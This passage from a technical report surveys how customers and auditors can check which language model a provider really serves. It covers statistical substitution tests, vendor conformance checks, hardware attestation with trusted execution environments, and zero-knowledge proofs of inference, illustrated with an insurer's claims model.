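Turn each answer into a long list of zeros and ones that records which token stands at each position. The Hamming kernel of two answers is the product of their lists, entry by entry, added up. Let μ_P be the average list for the claimed model, and define μ_Q and μ_R in the same way. MMD² is then the squared distance between averages, |μ_P − μ_Q|². Averages of mixtures are mixtures of averages, so μ_Q = (1 − r)μ_P + rμ_R, and therefore

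μ_P − μ_Q = r(μ_P − μ_R)

MMD²(P, Q) = r² × MMD²(P, R)

With one answer in five replaced, r is 0.2 and the squared distance falls to 4% of its value under full replacement. The noise in the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/N for an honest service, so the customer needs about 25 times as many answers to detect a signal 25 times smaller. A test that needs 250 answers from the API to detect full replacement would need about 6,250 with one answer in five replaced, and 25,000 with one in ten.

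Cai and colleagues ran this experiment with the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, replacing some answers with ones from the 8-bit version. At 20% replacement, the power fell to roughly 0.05, the same as the false-accusation rate. With smaller models, the power stayed below 0.2 even when every answer came from the 8-bit version. This fits poorly with the earlier simulations, in which the same kind of test did well against every alteration except the 16-bit one.

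### Counting telltale answers

The r² penalty applies to tests that average over all the answers. A customer can do better if the substitute sometimes gives answers that the claimed model almost never would. IRIS, the method behind the gateway audit by Zhang and colleagues, looks for such answers by asking for random digits, coin flips or numbers. Language models are poor at randomness, and their biases differ from model to model. A classifier trained on known models scores how unusual each reply is for the claimed model, and a score above a cut-off counts as evidence of a substitute.

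Suppose the claimed model produces tells in a share a of its replies and the substitute in a share b. The expected share of tells from a mixed service is f = (1 − r)a + rb, so the customer can solve for the replaced share:

r = (f − a) / (b − a)

If a is 2%, b is 52% and 12% of the replies are tells, the provider is diverting about 20% of requests.

When a is practically zero, a single tell is enough to reject. The chance that m queries produce none is (1 − rb)^m. With b = 0.5 and r = 0.2, the customer needs 29 queries for a 95% chance of seeing a tell, and with r = 0.1 it needs 59. Halving the replaced share only doubles the number of queries, whereas the MMD test would need four times as many answers. This works only if distinctive replies exist, and two very similar models may not have any. Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed then returns to the order of 1/r².

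IRIS estimates these rates in a pilot on known models and fixes the number of queries before sending any to the suspect service. Fixing the number in advance also stops a suspicious customer from querying until the result looks bad. The researchers simulated a cheating gateway by mixing real replies from 17 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. With 80 queries and 30% of requests diverted, the average power was 0.85 and the false-accusation rate was 1.7%. When the substitute was among the known models, the estimated share of diverted requests was off by about 0.04. These figures cover 218 of the 272 pairs of models. Many of the other 54 pairs were close relatives, which a provider looking for a cheaper stand-in might well choose.

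### Probabilities and ranks

Some APIs return the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token. Cai and colleagues regard these log-probabilities as the strongest evidence available from software, because even quantisation changes them. The customer runs the same weights, computes the log-probabilities independently and looks for differences larger than a change of chips or software would cause. But the provider can stop returning log-probabilities. In the Berkeley survey of March 2025, Amazon's Bedrock service and Anthropic returned none, and OpenAI returned them only for the 20 most probable tokens. The customer also can't run this check on a closed model, because its weights aren't available.

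*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gives some of the same benefit without the provider's numbers. The customer sends each prompt to the API once and to their own copy of the model 100 times. They then use the local copy to score every answer. At each step, the copy ranks the possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer. If the API's answer scores higher than 63 of the 100 local answers, its percentile is 0.63. Over many prompts, an honest service produces percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch near 1, the API is choosing unlikely tokens too often. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard test for uneven spread, gives the p-value.

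Zhu and colleagues compared their rank test with the MMD test at 100 API calls each, averaging each test's power over every replaced share from none to all. For a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma-2-9B, the rank test averaged 0.39 and the MMD test 0.21. For the 8-bit version, both averaged about 0.05. The rank test was also less affected by a harmless formatting difference in a service hosting a Mistral model, which left out the space at the start of each answer and so shifted every character one place to the left. The MMD test, which compares answers character by character, rejected every time, while the rank test had a rejection rate of 0.19. When the researchers restored the space, the MMD test's rate dropped to 0.21.

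### Fingerprints

Fingerprinting, the method used in the shadow API audit, looks for the closest match among known models. According to Lu and colleagues, LLMmap sends a model a few crafted questions and gives the answers to a trained classifier. Classifiers can also identify models from ordinary text. Cai and colleagues cite earlier results of about 98% accuracy in telling different models apart, and about 80% for larger and smaller models in the same series. When they trained such classifiers to distinguish four models from their 8-bit versions, accuracy stayed near 50%, about what guessing would achieve.

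*KBF* (2026) tests a model on facts at the edge of its knowledge, where it tends to repeat characteristic wrong answers. The researchers report detecting all 155 substitutions they tried across 16 endpoints and wrongly rejecting none of the 16 controls. However, the controls compared a service with itself, which is an easier test for an honest provider to pass than a comparison between different configurations of the same model.

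### When honest services fail

Lu and colleagues tried six existing tests on that harder case. Their honest service was a coding agent running Qwen3.5-27B in nine authorised configurations, including reasoning on or off, different system prompts, and an official 8-bit release. Each test compared the service with one reference configuration. Model Equality Testing, the rank test and IRIS rejected the service in every audit where the provider had switched reasoning off. *KBF* wrongly rejected it in 67.5% of audits of one standard reasoning preset.

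With Lu and colleagues' own measurements and a single reference configuration, the average false-accusation rate on open models rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as the audit grew from one batch of coding tasks to four. The tests were working as intended, because a service with reasoning switched off has a different output distribution from the reference, and a good test detects a real difference more reliably as the data grow. With enough data, the customer would accuse the honest provider almost every time.

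Their remedy, CertClaim, tests the claim against the whole list of authorised configurations. The auditor first runs the claimed model on coding tasks in each configuration and records how it behaves. It then gives similar tasks to the suspect service through agent software that the auditor controls. The tasks come in pairs that differ in one respect. For instance, the auditor might ask the agent to check its work in only one of the two versions, or make a command fail once in that version to see how the agent recovers.

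The auditor uses these sessions to measure the order in which the agent inspects, edits and tests code, the number and length of its calls, and, for open models, the probability of its words under the claimed weights. Separate probes, including adapted versions of earlier tests, test the model more directly. For each configuration g, the auditor combines the shuffling tests and the probes into one p-value, p_g, corrected for the number of tests. The auditor rejects the claim only if every p_g is at or below α.

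An honest provider uses one of the listed configurations, and the p-value for that configuration is α or below with probability at most α. The audit rejects only when the p-values for all listed configurations are that low, so it falsely accuses an honest provider with probability at most α. This guarantee assumes that the provider stays in one configuration throughout the audit, so it does not cover a service that switches between permitted configurations partway through.

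CertClaim also requires a single configuration to explain all the evidence. Suppose a 4-bit substitute works like the claimed model with reasoning off, but its word choices match the claimed model only in the default setting. If CertClaim matched each kind of evidence to a different configuration, the substitute would pass. In one comparison, the substitute was a 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-27B running in an authorised configuration. Requiring a single configuration caught it in every audit, while allowing different ones caught it in 66.7%.

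Lu and colleagues tested eight claimed models in 18 settings and report the results as AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen audit of a substitute looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen audit of an honest service, so 0.5 is guessing. CertClaim averaged 0.992, and the best earlier method 0.762. It kept false accusations within statistical reach of the 5% limit in all 18 settings, which no earlier method did in more than 12. The averages by type of substitute show how uneven the older tests are:

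| Method | Another family | Same developer | Further training | Quantised | Merged with a sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| LLMmap | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Rank-based test | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| *KBF* | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| IRIS | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| AgentProv (choice among equivalent tools) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
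| CertClaim | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

A value below 0.5 means that honest services in unusual configurations tended to look more suspicious than the substitutes did. CertClaim itself does poorly when the provider has blended the model's weights with those of a closely related model. Some of these blends changed the agent's behaviour less than the authorised settings did, and every method failed on them. Partial diversion was easier to detect. When a quarter of the traffic went to a substitute, one batch of tasks was enough to detect it in 71% to 100% of audits, depending on the claimed model.

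CertClaim is a preprint from November 2026, and these figures come from its developers. It also needs trustworthy examples of the claimed model's behaviour in every authorised configuration. The auditor can generate these from the public weights if the model is open, but for a closed model they have to come from the developer's service. A customer can therefore use CertClaim to check a reseller of GPT-5.4, but not to check OpenAI itself.

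*API-TAIL* (2026) tests text-only APIs for partial substitution while allowing for different legitimate configurations. It reports that existing tests, once adjusted to accept the same configurations, had no power against 10% substitution with 200 requests. Like IRIS, it relies on individual answers that reveal substitution, in this case answers that are untypical of the claimed model at any temperature. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints for two open models. With 10% of answers replaced, its power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings.

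### Tests that developers run on vendors

The developer of an open model has a trustworthy reference to compare against, and its reputation can suffer when other companies serve the model badly. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, publishes conformance tests for these vendors. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists tests of image handling, long mathematical answers, coding and tool calls, which are structured requests from the model to run another program. Moonshot includes the long answers because they reveal damage from quantisation that does not show up on short benchmarks, which fits the nearly identical MMLU scores in the Berkeley study. The company also gives vendors early access to models so that they can check their systems before customers run into problems, and it plans a public leaderboard.

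EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a documentation page for evaluation software, explains the tool-call check. The software replays Moonshot's official prompts at the vendor's endpoint, then compares the tool calls and how each response ended with stored results from Moonshot's own API. One score, F1, measures how closely the prompts on which the vendor's model calls a tool match those on which Moonshot's does. If the official service calls a tool on 100 prompts and the vendor's model calls one on 90, with 81 prompts in both groups, then 90% of the vendor's calls are right and it makes 81% of the calls it should. F1 combines these two percentages into a score of 0.85.

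A vendor with the right weights could still score low if it used an old chat template, the pattern that turns a conversation into the model's input. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post from the makers of the widely used serving software vLLM, describes an attempt to reproduce Moonshot's tool-calling results and advises users to take versions of Kimi K2 with updated templates. A high score is evidence of equal performance on these tasks, but it doesn't show which weights produced it. That may be enough for a customer who mainly needs an agent that calls tools correctly.

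Customers of closed models have no such outside reference, but they can still check whether the model has changed. Gao and colleagues point out that the reference sample can be the API's own earlier answers. A firm could save a few hundred answers on the day it chooses a hosted model and test new answers against them every month. A statistically significant difference would reveal a silent update, though the firm would not know whether it had the advertised model on the first day.

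All these methods assume that the provider treats test prompts like other traffic. A provider that recognises them can answer them with the claimed model and send everything else to a cheaper one. Using ordinary-looking prompts, as the rank test does, makes this harder but still possible. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method yet lets users reliably catch a determined provider, and favour hardware attestation instead.

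## Hardware attestation of the running model

Hardware attestation takes evidence of a model's identity from the machine that runs it, rather than inferring it from the model's answers as statistical tests do. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates a computation from the machine's operator and can sign a report of the code and data loaded there. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory and switches off debugging tools, so an administrator who controls the rest of the machine can't read or change the running program.

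Early TEEs had little memory and needed purpose-built software. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* describes how confidential virtual machines now let ordinary programs run with the same kind of protection. Newer GPUs, the chips that perform most of a language model's computation, can also run in a protected mode. Zhou and colleagues report that on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs this mode adds less than 7% overhead for most language-model queries, and that the overhead comes mainly from encrypting data travelling between the main processor and the GPU.

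### From start-up to signed report

Hardware attestation begins with a measured boot, in which the server hashes each piece of software before running it, from the firmware through the operating system to the program that will serve the model. It records the hashes in a register that software can extend but not overwrite. If the register holds m and the next piece of software is s, the new value is H(m, H(s)), where H is a hash function. The final value, called the measurement, depends on every piece and on their order, so changing one line of the operating system's code produces a different measurement.

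The hardware then signs a report containing the measurement and a small amount of data from the program. The signing key stays inside the hardware, and a chain of certificates links it to the manufacturer's root key. A valid signature shows that the manufacturer's genuine hardware produced the report. The program usually includes a random number chosen by the other party, which prevents anyone from passing off an old report as new. It also includes its public encryption key, so the other party can send it messages that nothing outside the TEE can read.

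*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes how a verifier checks an attestation. The verifier confirms the signature using the manufacturer's certificates and revocation list, then compares the measurement with a published list of expected values. If the program is open source and its build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always compiles to an identical file, the verifier can build the program and compute the expected value independently. If the program is secret, the developer has to supply the value, and a match shows only that some program with that hash is running.

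To identify the model, attestation has to cover the weights as well as the program that loads them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends that the program in the TEE be a generic loader, which receives encrypted weights and can run many different models. The loader's measurement is the same whichever model it runs, so it must also hash the weights and include the hash in its part of the report. In the design described in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the TEE hashes the weights once at start-up, then signs a statement for each answer that ties that hash to the inputs, the system prompt and the output.

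### One denied claim, from server to letter

Suppose the insurer runs its claims model this way, and the examiner's report quotes c, the commitment to the model's weights. The burst-pipe claim would then go through seven steps.

1. The server starts, and the hardware measures the firmware, the operating system and the loader. The loader's source code is public and contains the cut-off of 0.5.
2. The loader sends a signed report to the insurer's key server, which checks the measurement and releases the decryption key for the weights in a form that only this TEE can use.
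3. The loader decrypts the weights w and the random number r, computes H(w, r), and stops unless the result equals c.
4. The customer's claim file arrives. The model gives it a score of 0.62, which is above the cut-off, so the decision is to deny.
5. The loader hashes c, the claim file, the decision and a random number that the customer's software sent with the claim. The hardware signs this hash along with the measurement.
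6. The insurer sends the customer the letter and the signed report.
7. The customer's software checks the signature and looks for the measurement on the published list. It then recomputes the hash from the c in the examiner's report, the customer's copy of the claim file, the random number and the decision in the letter.

If everything matches, the customer has good evidence that the examined weights produced the denial from the claim as submitted. If the insurer had altered the file, or an employee had changed an approval to a denial, the hashes in step 7 would differ.

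The check becomes harder if the insurer adds internal documents, such as a fraud score, to the file. The loader could then sign a Merkle root, a single hash computed from the hashes of the individual documents. This would let the customer confirm that their own documents were included unaltered, but they still wouldn't know what else the model read.

Signed reports would also help the firm that buys a hosted language model, especially against partial diversion, which is hard to detect from answers alone. If every answer had to come with a signed report, the answer to a diverted request would have either a report with the wrong weights hash or no valid report.

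### Attestable Audits

In the insurer's chain, the customer still has to trust the examiner's account of the test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, University of Cambridge, 2025) describes a protocol that runs the test inside a TEE as well, which gives evidence for the second premise, that the examiner carried out the examination as reported. The paper assumes that the provider won't share its weights, that the auditor will show the test only to a regulator, and that both are using someone else's computer. The protocol has three steps.

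In an optional preparation step, a TEE receives the encrypted model, quantises it and signs a statement containing the hashes of the original and quantised versions. This is useful when the audit has to run on hardware too small for the original.

For the audit, a fresh TEE publishes a signed report with a public key. The provider uses the key to encrypt the model, and the auditor uses it to encrypt the test code and data. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps the test code and the model from interfering with anything else. The TEE then produces one overall result, R, and signs a statement tying R to the hashes of the model, code and data. The statement goes into a transparency log, a public record of such statements.

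When the model goes into service, another TEE downloads the audit statement and includes it in its own first report. It hashes the model that the provider loads and shuts down if the hash doesn't match. A user then sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with a new signed statement covering the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and R. The user can check this statement against the log to confirm that the answer came from a model that scored R in that audit. The user can also keep the statement and use it to show a regulator a bad answer that the audit didn't cover.

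Schnabl and colleagues set six security goals for the protocol:

| Goal | What it requires | How the protocol provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Model verifiability | Reports contain hashes of the weights and code | The TEE hashes what it loads |
| Audit verifiability | Results belong to an approved version of the audit | The signed statement includes hashes of the test code and data |
| Confidentiality | Weights and test data stay secret | Each party encrypts its files for the TEE |
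| Transparency | Outsiders can see the hashes and verify the build | The log and the build scripts are public |
| Statelessness | Nothing from one user's session remains for the next | Each session starts in a new TEE with empty memory and no lasting storage |
| Output verifiability | Users can authenticate each answer | The TEE signs a statement for every prompt and answer |

If the examiner had published the hash of all 1,060 claims beforehand, the insurer's staff could not have dropped 60 awkward ones unnoticed under this protocol, because a result for the remaining 1,000 would have a different data hash.

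The prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which ran on CPUs without GPUs. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, stored at 4 bits to save memory. The researchers gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU for knowledge, XSum for summarising news articles, and ToxicChat for toxic responses. They repeated the tests without an enclave, and on a GPU with the 16-bit model.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
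|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

With the same number of cores, the enclave was only about 10% slower, but it cost 2.2 times as much per token because it needed a larger machine. It cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. An ordinary processor without an enclave cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU, which is the paper's headline figure, so most of the extra cost came from doing without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as small as fivefold on confidential-computing GPUs, and the Hopper measurements suggest it could be much lower.

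The preparation step lets a provider audit the small version and serve the original, using the signed statement to show that one came from the other. But the statement doesn't show that the two behave alike, and faster hardware would not change that. In the prototype, the 16-bit model scored 7.5 points higher on MMLU than the 4-bit model in the enclave, partly because the runs used different context lengths. An insurer that audited a quantised claims model and served the original could not use the statement to show that the two handle claims alike.

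### What services in use let outsiders check

Most confidential inference systems use attestation to protect data, and this doesn't necessarily identify the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways of handling prompts. The client can encrypt a prompt so that only the TEE can read it, or the provider can decrypt the prompt and pass it to the TEE. Only the first method keeps the prompt secret from the provider, but either can identify the model if the TEE signs the hash of the weights. A generic loader can keep prompts secret without revealing which model it runs.

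The largest deployment with detailed public documentation is probably Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. It began in 2024 on Apple's own chips. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the service would also run on Google Cloud, using Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. NVIDIA says the GPUs are from its Blackwell generation.

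Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. For any component that could leak user data, attestation depends on at least two independent manufacturers. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, points out that compromising Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone would therefore not break the chain of attestation. Apple promises to publish every binary for inspection and to give security researchers access to live servers. It planned to phase in the full protections on Google Cloud over the summer of 2026.

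An outsider can check much about the software that handles a request. But Apple's stated requirements concern privacy and control, such as keeping no data after a request and preventing attackers from singling out a user. They do not include a promise that the answer came from a named model with a published test score.

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, offers business customers a service called Model Vault Encrypted. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that an independent service run by Intel checks the attestation evidence, so a customer can see the result before sending any data. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, customers don't have to trust Cohere or the cloud provider, and can audit the build process and the software images that run inside the protected machine. Some of the hardware vendor's firmware remains closed. A customer who also wants to identify the model would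 have to confirm that the attested measurements cover its weights.

*Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design by Anthropic, which had not announced a product based on it at the time. A small trusted loader decrypts prompts and weights, while most of the serving software runs outside it and can change often. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server after several engineers have reviewed them. The stated aims are to protect users' data and prevent theft of the weights. Anthropic also suggests that the loader might one day require a signature from a safety classifier before running the model, which would give outsiders evidence about a safeguard as well as privacy.

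Attestation can also protect a model from the customer who hosts it. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a specification from the company OPAQUE in which a key broker releases the key that decrypts the model's weights only to approved hardware running approved software. The public test suite has 91 checks, but they use synthetic evidence and skip the GPU's cryptographic verification, so passing them doesn't show that a particular machine is secure.

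A provider that wants to prove which model it runs can build on rented machines. Lugani and Narjala (2026), writing for Google Cloud, describe TEE-based services for inference and fine-tuning. But *Beyond Training* (2026) found that, as of September 2026, no vendor offered certificates that tie an output to its input, the weights and the TEE's configuration. The closest features it found were signatures that Anthropic and Google attach to a model's intermediate reasoning.

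### Signed receipts from AI chips

Some researchers want AI chips to produce this evidence routinely. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, open-source processor that has access to all data going in and out of the chip. This guarantee processor would sign "receipts" recording what data the chip processed and how. Large models run on many chips, so each chip would pass on its receipt with its partial result, and the guarantee processors would combine the receipts.

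Combining receipts also hides details. If three chips contribute 2, 3 and 4 trillion operations to a result, the combined receipt could record 9 trillion, or just "less than 10 trillion". A verifier would learn that the total was below an agreed limit without learning how the provider had divided the work.

Petrie and colleagues list three kinds of deployment claim that receipts for inference could support: that the model in service is one that passed a required evaluation, that particular safeguards against misuse were active, and that an automated system was monitoring the model. For the hosted language model, a receipt might show that a safety filter had processed a request before the model answered it, but not how well the filter recognises dangerous requests.

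Receipts could also help show that a provider's chips did not run other models. Suppose a provider has 100 chips, or 72,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If receipts record 70,000 chip-hours running the named model and 2,000 idle, those chips had no time to run anything else. The provider could still have used other chips, so the verifier needs a complete inventory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a related trick, in which a provider mixes compliant chips with others that exchange data without logging it. It suggests that each chip require a certificate from its neighbours before working with them.

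*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes a simpler version based on the trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that can sign measurements. For each answer, software records the time, hashes of the query and response, the weights hash, the device, the quantisation level and the serving software version. The TPM signs this record, and the software stores it in a hash-linked log. Recording the quantisation level would help show whether the provider used an authorised configuration. But the TPM signs whatever record the software supplies, so the verifier also has to check that the software was an approved version.

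A receipt signed by the provider's own software is weaker still. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) objects that such a receipt comes from the party suspected of cheating. *AEX* (2026), which proposes signed records for language-model APIs, acknowledges that these records do not prove which exact weights or hardware were used. The records can still show whether a reseller altered a request or an answer in transit, if the customer trusts the signer.

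Chips with the full guarantee processor do not exist yet. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security and the complexity of the rules they can check. They also note that a chip can verify a claim automatically only if someone can state it precisely, which may be impossible for a claim that a model is "safe".

### What a valid signature leaves open

Attestation shows what the machine loaded. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) puts it, attestation proves "code identity, not benignity". Every attestation report about the insurer's model can be valid while the model keeps repeating past adjusters' mistakes. Attestation can also miss accidental software faults. The compiler fault that affected Claude in August 2025 could have occurred inside a TEE with every hash matching, because the approved program would itself have been faulty.

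Public source code helps only if someone competent reads it and can connect it to the running program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that whoever controls the build could add hidden functions after the review. A reproducible build lets other parties detect this by compiling the source themselves. Where that isn't possible, they can analyse the finished program, which takes more work.

When the code is secret, Imamura proposes running the review in TEEs. One TEE compiles the private source and signs the hashes of the source and the finished program. Another runs automated checks on the same source and signs the results. A verifier who links the two signed statements learns that the running program passed those checks, without seeing the code. Imamura's prototype ran a security scanner on Python code in an Intel TEE. The method can also examine model weights directly, though fewer checks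 exist for weights. Imamura cautions that a developer could run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so the people relying on the results should specify the audit in advance.

*FlashProve-Next* points out that a TEE shifts trust to the chip manufacturer's root keys and firmware, and to the chip's resistance to leaks through side channels such as timing. Using several manufacturers reduces dependence on any one of them, but Schnabl and colleagues describe a trade-off. Running an audit separately on several kinds of TEE lets each user choose which result to trust, but a break in any one TEE could expose the secret weights and test data. Apple's arrangement instead requires evidence from more than one manufacturer for the same system.

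Physical security is especially difficult for model assurance because the party under suspicion may own the machine. In 2025, researchers with physical access to the hardware broke protections of this kind. Someone who extracts a signing key can produce valid reports for a model that never ran, and Help Net Security notes that nobody can tell from a signature that the key was stolen. Manufacturers can revoke a stolen key's certificate, but only after somebody discovers the theft. OPAQUE's specification of September 2026 refers readers to the research on physical attacks and does not claim to solve the problem.

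Current designs rely partly on the physical security of the building. Anthropic says it will depend on its computing suppliers for this until hardware support improves. Petrie and colleagues want an enclosure that can resist a hostile state and that erases the signing key if anyone tampers with the enclosure. The insurer's cheapest improvement would be to rent its servers from a company with no stake in its claims decisions. Forging a report through physical access would then require that company's help or a break-in.

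Even so, the insurer or the hosted model's provider has to agree to all this. Zhou and colleagues stress that customers can neither switch on a TEE nor check its reports unless the provider makes them available. Zero-knowledge proofs also require the provider's cooperation. They need no trusted chip, but the prototype covered by Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) had an overhead of about 72 times per GPU.

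## Zero-knowledge proofs about a private model

Like a signed hardware report, a zero-knowledge proof can link the burst-pipe denial to the examined model, but it doesn't require anyone to trust a chip manufacturer. The insurer computes the proof from its secret weights and sends it with the denial letter. Anyone with the claim file, the decision and the published commitment can check the proof without learning anything else about the weights.

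### Statement and witness

A proof system has a prover (here the insurer) and a verifier (here the customer's software). They agree on a public statement and on what would count as evidence for it. Cryptographers call this evidence the witness, and the prover keeps it secret. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, also use an insurer that approves or denies claims as their example. For the burst pipe, the statement consists of the commitment c, the claim file x and the decision y. The witness is the weights w and the random number r. It supports the statement if both of these are true:

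- c = H(w, r)
- f(x, w) = y

A zero-knowledge proof system must have three properties:

- Completeness: an insurer that has a valid witness and follows the protocol always convinces the verifier.
- Knowledge soundness: a prover that convinces the verifier has a valid witness, except with negligible probability.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns only that the statement is true.

The proof must show that the insurer has suitable weights, not just that such weights exist. So many files share each hash value that some set of weights almost certainly matches c and produces whatever decision the insurer wants, even though nobody could find it. Knowledge soundness means that the insurer has the weights used in the proof. Because the commitment is binding, these must be the weights it committed to.

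### From a neural network to equations

Proof systems work with whole numbers in a finite field, where only the remainder after division by a large prime p counts, so the insurer must convert its model to fixed-point arithmetic. With a scale of 1,000, a weight of 0.4137 becomes 414 and an input of 2.5 becomes 2,500. Their product is 1,035,000, which the program divides by 1,000 to restore the scale. The result, 1,035, stands for 1.035, while the exact answer is 1.03425.

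Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum of weights times inputs. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check such a sum without adding it up. Suppose the secret weights are 3, 1, 4 and 2, the inputs from the claim file are 2, 5, 1 and 3, and the insurer says that the sum of the products is 21. Place each list on the corners of a square, at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and extend it to other points with a formula that matches the corners:

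w(s, t) = 3 + s − 2t

x(s, t) = 2 − s + 3t − st

The check then takes four steps.

1. The insurer sends the polynomial g(s) = w(s,0)x(s,0) + w(s,1)x(s,1), which works out as 11 + 2s − 3s². The verifier confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 11 + 10 = 21.
2. The verifier picks a random s, say 5. Since g(5) = −54, the insurer now has to show that w(5,0)x(5,0) + w(5,1)x(5,1) = −54, a sum of two products instead of four.
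3. The insurer sends h(t) = w(5,t)x(5,t) = −24 − 10t + 4t². The verifier confirms that h(0) + h(1) = −54 and picks a random t, say 3, which gives h(3) = −18.
4. Only one product is left. The verifier computes x(5,3) = −9 from the claim file, and the insurer uses its commitment to prove that w(5,3) = 2. The product is −18, as required.

If the insurer had claimed 22, it would have had to send a false polynomial in step 1. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so with s drawn from billions of possible values, the insurer would almost certainly have to defend another false claim in the next step. It would eventually fail because the weights are fixed. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds.

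In step 4, the insurer has to prove a single value computed from its weights. The hash H(w, r) is awkward for this because the insurer could open it only by revealing the whole file. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes commitments that a prover can open at chosen points, some built from trees of hashes and others from elliptic curves.

Some parts of a network don't reduce easily to addition and multiplication, such as the exponentials in a language model or the comparison of a score with a cut-off. The prover handles these with a table of all valid input-output pairs. The table for the insurer's cut-off would need 1,001 rows, one for each score from 0.000 to 1.000, and the insurer would prove that the pair "0.620, deny" is in it. A lookup argument can prove this for a huge number of pairs at once.

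The full proof links these checks from the decision back through each layer to the claim file. The prover can avoid a live exchange by computing the random challenges from a hash of everything it has sent so far. The result is a file anyone can check later.

As described, the protocol is sound but not zero-knowledge, because the value w(5,3) = 2 reveals information about the secret weights. Anyone with four independent values of this kind could work out all four weights. A zero-knowledge version masks such values with random numbers.

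### Commit, certify, prove

Luck and colleagues describe how these proofs fit together in an audit. For the insurer, there would be three stages.

1. The insurer publishes the commitment c.
2. The auditor supplies 1,000 past claims with the right decisions. The insurer proves that the committed model decides at least 940 of them correctly, and the auditor signs a certificate that quotes c.
3. With each letter, the insurer sends a proof that the committed model produced the decision from that customer's file. The customer checks the proof against the c in the certificate.

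| | What it states | What it does not state |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The insurer has fixed one set of weights | That the model is accurate or in use |
| Proof to the auditor | The committed model agrees with the answer key on at least 940 of these 1,000 claims | That the answer key is right, or that the model does as well on other claims |
| Proof to the customer | The committed model produces this decision from this file | That the decision is correct, that the file is true, or that other customers' decisions came from the same model |

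The order of the first two stages matters because, as Luck and colleagues show, if an insurer sees the test claims before committing, it can obtain a valid proof for a model that fails on new claims.

The second proof supports the premise that the examiner carried out the examination as reported, because it covers every claim on the auditor's list. The third proof supports the premise that the deployed model is the examined one, but only for answers that come with a proof. A hosted provider that proved one answer in ten could use a cheaper model for the other nine.

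### zkLLM and its successors

The zkLLM system, published in 2024, was probably the first to prove the output of a large language model at a realistic size. For the largest model it handled, with 13 billion parameters, it needed 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens, plus 986 seconds to commit to the weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) later ran zkLLM on a model with 7 billion parameters and reported a proving time of 388 seconds.

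*DiFR* (2025) quotes an estimate that zkLLM would take 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, plus 23 days for commitments. This looks far too high because it assumes a separate pass and a new commitment for every token. The commitment to the weights can be reused, and once the answer exists, one pass over the prompt and answer computes the model's scores at every position. Xia and colleagues note that recent systems prove a whole generated sequence at once.

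Progress since then has been fast. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, also aims to catch providers that secretly serve smaller models. It proves an inference by GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, in 21.8 seconds on a CPU. DeepProve proves whole sequences from GPT-2 at up to 174 tokens per minute. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, so that many machines can work on one answer in parallel.

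Two results for much larger models appeared in November 2026. Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, proves answers from Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a prover for Qwen2.5-32B, which uses all 32.5 billion of its parameters for each token.

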